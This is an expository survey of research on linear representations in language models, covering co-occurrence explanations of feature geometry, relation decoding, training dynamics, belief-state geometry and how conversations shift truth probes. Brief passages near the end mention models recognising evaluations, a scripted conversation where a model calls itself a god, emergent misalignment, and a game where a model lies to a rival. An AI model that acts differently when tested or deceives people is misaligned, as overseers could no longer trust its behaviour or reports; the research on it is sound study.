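The limited number of dimensions also helps. Vectors with one dimension per word could reproduce the artificial zeros, but vectors with 1,000 dimensions hold only the strongest patterns, which include the seasonal waves. In a smaller test, the team recovered the correct order using only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any month–month statistics. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't work as substitutes because they aren't seasonal.

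A word can be associated with a season and also have yes-or-no attributes. If the season and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the logarithm again turns their effects into a sum, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the seasonal circle and the attribute directions lie in orthogonal subspaces. The word's vector is then its position on the circle plus a contribution from each attribute, which fits the broader version of the linear representation hypothesis.

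### Chords, stars and family trees

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the argument from shifts along a calendar to any group of transformations that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. They prove that the group determines which patterns can be eigenvectors, so the text affects only how strong each pattern is. The patterns come from the group's irreducible representations, the basic building blocks of all the ways the group can act on a vector space. For shifts around a circle, the patterns are the waves described above.

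Music is one example. Composers can transpose the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) up or down, or invert them, which swaps major and minor. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table exactly symmetric under both operations captured 82% of the variation in how often chords occur near one another. The strongest pattern was a wave with five cycles per octave. A semitone then corresponds to a turn of 5 × 30 = 150 degrees, and a fifth, which is seven semitones, to 1,050 degrees, or 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart therefore end up next to each other, forming the circle of fifths. The cosine between the predicted and actual positions of the chords averaged 0.98. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same structure.

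Their other new example is a set of 188 stars and constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found arranged on a sphere in the activations of large language models. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts three patterns that vary slowly across the sky and form the sphere, then five that vary faster, and so on. Five of the seven models had patterns in this order. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the activations matched the true sky positions with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

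The evidence that this sphere comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues computed word vectors from four stargazing guides and got an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. They had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them tracked the true angles. The guides therefore show that such text exists, but not how much of it the models were trained on. In a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large, co-occurrence was unrelated to position in the sky, partly because the names of stars and constellations often have other meanings.

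Hierarchies need a different kind of symmetry. Karkada and colleagues listed them as unexplained in February 2026. In May, Nava and Wyart proposed an explanation, based on their finding that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. For example, a co-occurrence table for "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" might have 1 for each word with itself, 0.4 for two plants or two animals, and 0.1 for a plant and an animal. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flowers from trees, has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Broad distinctions therefore have larger eigenvalues than fine ones, and Nava and Wyart prove this for larger regular trees.

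Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the exponential formula alone and repeated the test that Park, Choe and colleagues applied to Gemma. The difference between a specific concept and its parent was again almost, but not exactly, orthogonal to the parent. This supports their view that hierarchies need no special mechanism. Words with several meanings remain a problem, as in the work on analogies and months, and Nava and Wyart excluded them.

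### From word vectors to transformers

All these proofs concern word vectors, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur together. A transformer also learns from word order and longer contexts, and nobody has derived its geometry from co-occurrence in the same way. The evidence that the theory extends to Gemma or Mistral is that the shapes found in these models match the ones it predicts.

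In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested how well co-occurrence predicts what happens inside transformers. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they measured the average attention from each token to every other token in each attention head. They then replaced the network's real attention with these fixed averages and ran it to predict each token's average activation vector at every layer. In GPT-2, the cosine between predicted and actual vectors stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 at the end, after subtracting the overall mean. Predictions for Llama models were less accurate.

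Adler and colleagues' predictions got worse when they replaced the average attention with co-occurrence counts from the same text, or when they used the first layer's attention pattern in every layer. The geometry thus depends on both the text and what each layer does. But average attention was strongly correlated with co-occurrence, which may be why a theory of word vectors works as well as it does for transformers.

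*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) helps connect word statistics to transformers by deriving a transformer's weights early in training. To a good approximation, these weights combine three statistics of the text: which token tends to follow which, which tokens are interchangeable, and which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same passage. In an experiment on natural language, the learned weights closely matched the derived formulas, even after the early stage that the theory covers.

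## When in training do linear representations form?

Word statistics can explain which shapes features take in a trained model, but not when those shapes appear. Researchers study the timing using checkpoints, copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Some developers also publish the training text, so researchers can count what appeared in the text used before each checkpoint. The most detailed evidence of this kind concerns facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

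### One linear map for each relation

A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet) through a relation (plays the instrument). Given "Miles Davis plays the", a transformer computes the object from the subject through many nonlinear layers. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that for some relations, multiplying the subject's representation by a single matrix and adding a constant vector approximates this whole computation. Such a map is called a linear relational embedding, or LRE.

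Let s be the activation vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o the final activation vector, from which the model predicts the object. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, o is a function of s, which we can write as F(s). An LRE approximates F as a tangent approximates a curve. In one dimension, the tangent to F(s) = s² at s = 3 is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 it gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. For vectors, the Jacobian J takes the place of the slope. Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight example subjects sᵢ:

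W = average of J(sᵢ)
b = average of [F(sᵢ) − J(sᵢ)sᵢ]
o ≈ βWs + b

The number β, usually above 1, corrects for W underestimating how much o changes from one subject to another. The J-lens uses a similar average, but over all kinds of text and without the constant b. As with the J-lens, every possible object has a direction in the middle layer. For "trumpet", that direction is βWᵀu(trumpet).

Hernandez and colleagues evaluated LREs with two scores. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same first token. Causality is the share of edits to s, computed from the LRE, that make a chosen new object the model's top prediction. For example, to change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", the instrument of Cat Stevens, the edit adds W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s, where o′ is the final activation vector for Cat Stevens. If W doubles the first of two coordinates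 and leaves the second alone, changing o by (−2, 1) requires changing s by (−1, 1).

Across 47 relations, tested mainly in GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half. It never exceeded 6% for the relation between companies and their chief executives, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. Using only a constant offset, as in word-vector analogies, did worse than using the matrix and the constant together. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the matrix alone did nearly as well as both together for relations between word forms, so the constant matters less for those relations.

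### A thousand co-occurrences

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause of these differences in the training text. They took 25 factual relations from the same dataset and fitted LREs to eight checkpoints of OLMo, a family of models with public training text. The checkpoints ranged from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. For each one, they counted how often each subject and its object had appeared in the same training sequence by that point. They relied mainly on causality, because an early checkpoint that gives the same answer to everything can score high on faithfulness.

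Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with counts of the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Merullo and colleagues treat a causality above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. On average, relations reached this level above roughly 1,000 co-occurrences per pair for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to tell. Some relations below these thresholds also had high causality.

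In the OLMo models, the threshold didn't depend on the stage of training. A pair of names that occurs at a steady rate and reaches 1,000 co-occurrences by 41 billion tokens will reach about 49,000 by 2 trillion. Relations this common were very likely to already have a good LRE at the first checkpoint.

A model can state facts correctly without representing them linearly. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples, but causality for this relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. Causality can also be higher than accuracy during training. For foods and their countries of origin, it reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%.

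### What the correlation leaves open

Repetition could plausibly cause linearity, for example because gradient descent's bias towards common directions takes many updates to have an effect. But common relations also differ from rare ones in other ways. Countries and capitals appear in a wide variety of sentences, while many company–executive pairs appear in only a few. The number of possible answers differs too. The data also include the same relations at several checkpoints, so the data points are not all independent. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text, which they considered too expensive.

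A small version of that experiment may be practical. One could invent a few dozen relations between made-up names, randomly assign each relation a number of co-occurrences from 250 to 16,000, and mix them into a small model's training text. Every name would appear equally often overall, so that only the pairings varied. Some relations would appear early in training and others late. If repetition makes the representations linear, causality should rise with the number of co-occurrences, regardless of when the relation appears. Further runs could vary the number of phrasings and possible answers.

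More recent evidence suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. A measure that ignores the relation had a stronger correlation with faithfulness, at 0.74. To compute it, they placed each subject before the neutral words "is known for" and used a Jacobian averaged over subjects of the same type to turn the subject's activation vector into a ranking of the vocabulary. They then checked how high the answer the model gives when asked about the relation appeared in that ranking. A country's capital typically ranked about 7th, and the LRE for capitals was 88% faithful, while the name of a person's father ranked around 5,100th, and that LRE was 7% faithful.

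Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject's activation vector already makes the answer prominent, before the model has processed the question. Frequency could still play a role, since training on text where "France" and "Paris" appear together thousands of times may make Paris prominent. In a related test, their LRE for capitals was right for 7 of 9 countries from the original dataset, but for only 5 of 13 added countries that are rarer in text. It gave "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco.

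The correlations of 0.82 and 0.46 are not directly comparable because Rohweder and colleagues used a newer model, measured faithfulness instead of causality, and counted co-occurrences in whole documents. Faithfulness can be misleading because it depends only on the first token. When asked where a person studied, OLMo-3 answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so an LRE can match that answer without identifying the university. Two relations about years initially had a faithfulness of 100% because the model and the LRE both predicted a space.

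### Estimating what a model has read

If linearity reflects frequency, it should reveal something about training text that a developer keeps secret. Merullo and colleagues tested this by fitting a regression on one model and using it to predict how often the objects of relations appeared in another model's training text. The table shows how often the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count:

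| Information used | Fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| LRE scores and answer probabilities | 65% | 49% |
| Answer probabilities only | 42% | 41% |
| None (always guess the average) | 31% | 41% |

LRE scores therefore contain information about frequency that the model's answers don't, but the estimates are rough and can depend heavily on the subject. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. The regression was barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often a subject and object appear together.

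### Why would a model keep track of truth?

Linear probes can also separate true statements from false ones, even when the statements concern unrelated subjects. It isn't obvious why a model that only learns to predict text would need such a feature, since its training text contains false statements too. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so recognising the first claim as false helps to predict the second.

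To check whether false claims cluster, they used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles about news events in which annotators had labelled how certain each event is. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", meaning that the text presents them as not having happened. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This is only indirect evidence that false claims cluster, because a sentence containing a certain-false event, such as "The talks did not resume", may be true.

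Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial dataset in which the hypothesis holds exactly. Each example contains a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a share ρ of the examples, both answers are correct. In the rest, both are random. If there are many possible answers, a model that knows which type of example it is reading reduces its average loss on the second answer by the binary entropy of ρ:

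saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The second figure averages a saving of about 6.6 bits on the 1% of examples that are false and 0.014 bits on the rest. A model that ignores the first answer gives the correct second answer a probability of about 99% and divides the remaining 1% among all possible answers. If it detects that the first answer was wrong, it can divide the full 100% among them. This makes its probability for the actual answer 100 times as high, which saves log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

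### How one layer separates true from false

The simplest model in the study has one attention layer, which gives equal weight to all tokens so far. Every token has an input vector and an output vector, all of length 1 and orthogonal to one another. In training, the layer learns a matrix that determines what each token contributes. "France" contributes the output vector of "Paris", its stored answer, minus its own input vector. "Paris" contributes the reverse. If all the coefficients are 1, the contributions add up as follows:

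France, Paris: (Paris_out − France_in) + (France_in − Paris_out) = 0
France, Rome: (Paris_out − France_in) + (Italy_in − Rome_out)

The stored answer and the observed answer cancel in the true statement. In the false statement, four orthogonal vectors remain, with a total squared length of 4.

A linear probe cannot use this difference yet. Together, the true statements "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" contain the same four tokens as the false statements "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Up to this point the model has only added vectors, so the activation vectors of the true pair have the same sum as those of the false pair. A linear probe can score both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it only if the two sums differ.

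Normalisation then divides each vector by its length. The vector at the answer token also includes the token's input vector and a position vector, each of length 1. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves the contributions above and so divides their squared length by 4. The total squared length is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 for a true statement and 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. After normalisation, the projection onto the position vector is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. The position vector now works as a truth direction, and a threshold of 0.64 separates the two groups perfectly.

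The cancellation also helps the model predict the second answer. After "France Paris Japan", the terms for "Paris" cancel, so "Tokyo" has the highest score. After "France Rome Japan", "Paris" and "Tokyo" have equal scores, so the prediction is less confident. Normalisation strengthens this effect because dividing by a smaller length increases the differences between scores.

### Memorising first, separating later

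The cancellation only works if the model has already memorised the right answers, which suggests that memorisation should come before linear separation. Ravfogel and colleagues observed this order when they trained all parts of a one-layer model, including the token vectors and the attention weights, on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not tell true from false examples until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting a correct second answer after a wrong first one. As in the simpler model, the separation appeared only after normalisation.

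The second phase started later when a larger share of the examples was true. This fits the benefit being smaller in that case, at only about 0.01 bits when ρ = 0.999. The separation still emerged at ρ = 0.999, but not when every example was true.

Small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on pairs of ordinary factual sentences, also memorised facts first and learned to separate true from false statements later. But each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so these experiments don't explain why one direction can capture truth across unrelated subjects.

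The team also tested Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Placing two false sentences instead of two true ones before a factual sentence made the correct ending 4.55 times less likely. Adding the difference in mean activations between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more likely again. The model therefore responds to false context as the hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't show that the clustering of falsehoods in its training text produced the truth direction.

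Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B provide a more direct comparison with the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each checkpoint a factual sentence after a context that was either entirely true or entirely false. They measured how often the model completed the sentence correctly, how well a linear probe recognised the type of context, and how much more uncertain the model was after false context:

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe score (0.5 = chance) | Extra uncertainty after false context |
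|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap much more in Pythia than in the toy model, and the probe improves while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows one way a truth direction can form, but the one in Pythia probably forms differently.

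### Following other features through training

Features that depend on single words appear early. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted linear probes to 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from the first 36,000 training steps. By step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, probes could distinguish sentences with morally loaded words, such as "betrayed", from sentences with neutral ones, such as "greeted". Sentiment followed at step 2,000 and grammatical errors at step 6,000. When the moral meaning depended on a combination of milder words, as in lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, probes could detect it from about step 5,000. These times partly reflect vocabulary, since a classifier given only the words present reached 63% accuracy on the word-combination test.

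Probes for morally loaded words averaged about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, so accuracy was of little use for studying the rest of training. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured how much random noise it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. Activations in late layers are about eight times as large as those in early layers, so the same noise disturbs them less. Before adjusting for size, late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, and this tolerance kept changing throughout the period studied. The adjustment reduced the difference between layers to a factor of about two and removed most of the later change.

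Angles between probe directions call for similar caution. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracks six directions for different kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, through the same checkpoints. Their average cosine was already only 0.06 before training, as expected for random vectors. An earlier run did not fix the random seed for fitting the probes, and this alone produced sudden jumps at some checkpoints.

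*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) instead looks for features without choosing them in advance. It uses crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that learn one shared dictionary for several checkpoints, and estimates how much each dictionary entry contributes to choosing the right verb form at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, the model relied on entries for particular strings, such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, it also used an entry for plural nouns that refer to people. New grammatical entries, such as one for nouns formed from verbs, continued to gain importance up to 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had stopped improving.

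The multilingual model BLOOM-1B similarly first had separate entries for individual languages, and later had more entries that worked across several languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. People described each entry by inspecting the texts on which it was most active, so the descriptions involve some judgement.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also uses crosscoders and reports that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. It also reports that the model learns statistics of the text first and features second. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) likewise found that features for particular subject areas emerge at identifiable points in training and at particular model sizes.

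A representation can also form before the model can use it. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how OLMo-2-7B looks up facts that a prompt states about several people. Early in training, the model's representation of a question came to depend on the order in which the prompt mentioned the people, instead of on the name in the question. The model could use this order to find the right fact only later in training.

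Some directions that matter for safety exist before a model receives any training as an assistant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for recognising a test at several stages of Olmo's training. The direction in the base model, trained only to predict text, had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the directions from the three later stages in the 7B model, and 0.83 in the 32B model. The directions from those later stages were almost identical to each other, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Nabi's direction for reasoning prompts changed much more during reinforcement learning, so a direction that is stable in one model and task may not be stable in another.

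## How does the text being read change the geometry?

Training fixes a model's weights, but its activation vectors also depend on the text it is reading. Some of this dependence arises because a model has to keep updating its estimate of what is producing a text to predict it well. For simple artificial texts, researchers can calculate in advance what shape those estimates should form. A prompt or a conversation can also rearrange the representations of words and statements that already had a place in activation space.

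### Keeping track of a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a simple process for generating text. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and either stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. Suppose it has two states, A and B, and two tokens, 0 and 1. From A, the process always emits 1, and it is equally likely to stay in A or move to B. From B, it is equally likely to emit 1 and stay in B, or to emit 0 and return to A.

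A reader who sees only the tokens often can't tell which state the process is in. The best they can do is assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token. Together, the probabilities make up the belief state. Suppose each state starts with probability 1/2. The process can emit a 1 by staying in A, moving from A to B, or staying in B, each with probability 1/4. Two of these three end in B, so after a 1 the probability of B rises to 2/3. A 0 can come only from B and always leads to A, so after a 0 the reader knows the process is in A.

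| Text so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows both end in 1 but call for different predictions, so the last token alone is not enough.

For the general formula, let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. In the example, T(0) has rows (0, 0) and (1/2, 0), and T(1) has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/2). If the row vector η₀ is the initial belief, the belief after the tokens x₁ to x_L is

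η = η₀T(x₁)T(x₂)…T(x_L) / (sum of the entries of η₀T(x₁)T(x₂)…T(x_L))

For the text "1 1", the product is (1/8, 3/8). Its entries add up to 1/2, the probability of this text, and dividing by 1/2 gives the predictive vector η = (1/4, 3/4). Two texts with the same predictive vector have the same probabilities for every continuation, so a predictor can treat them alike without losing accuracy.

### A fractal in the residual stream

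Belief probabilities add up to 1, so beliefs about three states lie in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer trained only on the tokens would reproduce the arrangement of beliefs. Its main process had three states and three tokens. Each token moves all beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle, and the next token does the same to that copy. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, with similar patterns at ever smaller scales.

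The team fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activation vectors to the beliefs of an ideal reader. The activations formed the predicted fractal in the plane this map picked out. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the regression had not imposed the shape.

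Beliefs can also contain information that isn't needed to predict the next token. A second process repeatedly emitted two random bits followed by their XOR. The first bit helps determine the third but gives no information about the second. In a transformer trained on this process, the distances between representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

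This second arrangement appeared only when the team combined the activations of all layers. The last block can discard the first bit, just as it can discard a review's sentiment. But a regression on all layers has more input variables, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the fractal.

The XOR task does not require a linear representation of beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves it perfectly without one, so the linear form must come from how transformers learn. They did not test whether the trained models use these beliefs to make predictions.

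### One subspace for each part

Real text depends on many things, such as its language, topic and tone. Tracking every combination would take an enormous number of dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model can track each of these separately instead.

Suppose two independent processes each have states A and B, and the probability of B is 3/4 in the first and 2/3 in the second. The four combinations then have probabilities of 1/12, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2. A joint representation needs three coordinates for them, since the fourth probability follows from the others. But the two numbers 3/4 and 2/3 contain the same information. The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. For five parts with three states each:

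joint: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions
factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

The experiments used three copies of the fractal process and two processes of a more general type. Each of the five needs two coordinates. At every step, each process emitted a symbol, and the team merged the five symbols into one of 432 tokens. Nothing about a token showed that it combined several symbols. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, while a joint representation would have needed 135. A larger model with 480 dimensions had room for the joint representation but still tended to use the factored one.

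The team found each part's subspace by varying that part's symbols and holding the other parts fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and together they spanned 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. The separation began in the token embeddings, before any attention.

In a second experiment, the parts influenced one another. Each part's behaviour depended on the symbols that earlier parts in a chain had emitted, but the model still needed only about ten dimensions. Because the token reveals those symbols, the parts are conditionally independent, and the reader can still update the belief about each one separately.

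Noise can break this condition. Suppose a token is equally likely to be genuine, in which case two parts are both in state A, or random, in which case each part independently has a 1/2 probability of being in A. The probability that both parts are in A is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. Each part on its own has a 3/4 probability of being in A, so a factored representation would imply 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, because it omits the correlation between the parts.

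Shai and colleagues replaced up to half of all tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this representation loses information. They mostly stayed there when the noise was 5% or less, but expanded later in training when it was higher. The researchers conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring, or tracking the parts separately. A simpler explanation for the order may be that gradient descent first learns to track the parts separately because that brings most of the possible improvement. Either way, these experiments give a reason why features might have their own subspaces, as the broader version of the linear representation hypothesis claims.

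### Belief states in more natural text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so a model reading it can't be compared with an ideal reader. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to generated text. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions at a time. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

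A small transformer then learned from these documents alone. A linear probe on its activations explained 49% of the variation in the ideal reader's beliefs and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader. Much of this doesn't depend on having learned the ring, since a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 41% on the same documents.

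The ring did affect how the model arranged the eight states themselves. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and looked for a plane in which the averages formed a circle. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, but it ranked near the middle in the control model. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages. Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch of direction, because traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, could produce a ring on their own.

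In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of dictionary directions whose combinations fill a triangle or tetrahedron. If a position inside such a shape represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single direction in the group. Five of 13 candidates passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three random groups did. One of the five, which seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, also had the highest steering score of any group, at 0.42. But a random group reached 0.36, and Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

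### Maps learned from a prompt

A prompt can also give familiar words a new arrangement in activation space. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025; a different Park from the one behind the causal inner product) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list of words by walking from neighbour to neighbour, then gave Llama-3.1-8B the list but not the grid. As the list grew, the words' average activation vectors came to form the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching the ring used to generate the prompt.

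The team measured the match with the Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum over neighbouring words i and j of |h(i) − h(j)|²

Here h(i) is the average activation vector of word i. Suppose four words form a ring and their vectors lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The energy is 4 if all neighbours in the ring are at adjacent corners, and 6 if two of the four neighbouring pairs are at opposite corners. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at choosing valid next words. The energy never fell to zero, as it would have if all the words had the same vector.

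Existing geometry can survive this process. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled order on a ring, the model learned to follow the new order, but the two directions of greatest variation in its activations still showed the days in their usual circular order. The new ring appeared in the next two directions.

Researchers dispute whether the model infers a map at all. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arditi argued in March 2026 that induction heads explain the results. These attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next, which requires only local transitions. The traces that Jerpelea excluded could also affect these results, because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour. If a word's activation vector retains some of the previous word, averaging will pull neighbours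 together.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. With equal amounts of each, they found the grid and the ring in orthogonal subspaces. They would expect simple copying to blend the two shapes into one. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations shifted predictions towards the grid, while adding random vectors had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and inference both play a role.

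Parts of this evidence are weak. Replacing the final activation in a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt made the model favour grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt. But the model may have seen those pairs in the grid prompt and copied them there. The paper's version of the energy, which should fall as the ring becomes clearer, rose slightly from 0.785 to 0.828.

Even when a map forms, a model may not be able to use it for much. In Park and colleagues' task, the model only has to predict the next word of the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) adds a version with several tokens of instructions between the walk and the prediction, and reports that models have difficulty using what they have learned.

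### True statements on the false side

Conversations can have a similar effect on features such as truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, and fitted a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

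This might only show that the probe had learned to recognise the answer expected of the model, so the team fitted new probes on normal and opposite-day examples together. They then replayed two scripted conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which it endorses the power of chakras and calls itself a god. Basic science questions stayed on the correct sides, but questions about the conversation's topic switched sides. The chakra conversation is the clearer case because the right answers about a model's consciousness are more open to dispute. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

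In these experiments, the probe's direction stayed fixed and the statements' representations moved along it. They could move back quickly, as when two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious and the readings alternated with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. The shifts were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing, and don't take the shifts as evidence that its knowledge has changed. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a related experiment in which one language model's assertion shifted another's representation of whether a claim was true.

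Context might also change a feature's direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. The vectors with and without the passage were almost orthogonal in early layers and most similar in the middle layers, though never identical. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. However, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. So the angle measures how a passage changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, which may not be how it changes the direction of truth.

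Playing a role doesn't always change a truth probe's readings much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. When only prompted, the model answered every question about its identity in character, but the probe's readings changed little. After the model was trained on in-character answers, the readings for claims that the figure would have believed, but that are now known to be false, moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. In a model with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples causes much broader bad behaviour, the shift was 28% for false claims about historical atrocities.

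### What a probe measures on unfamiliar text

The opposite-day problem can arise whenever a probe is trained on situations in which the model is supposed to tell the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied it with a game in which a prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe fitted only on ally examples could be measuring either one.

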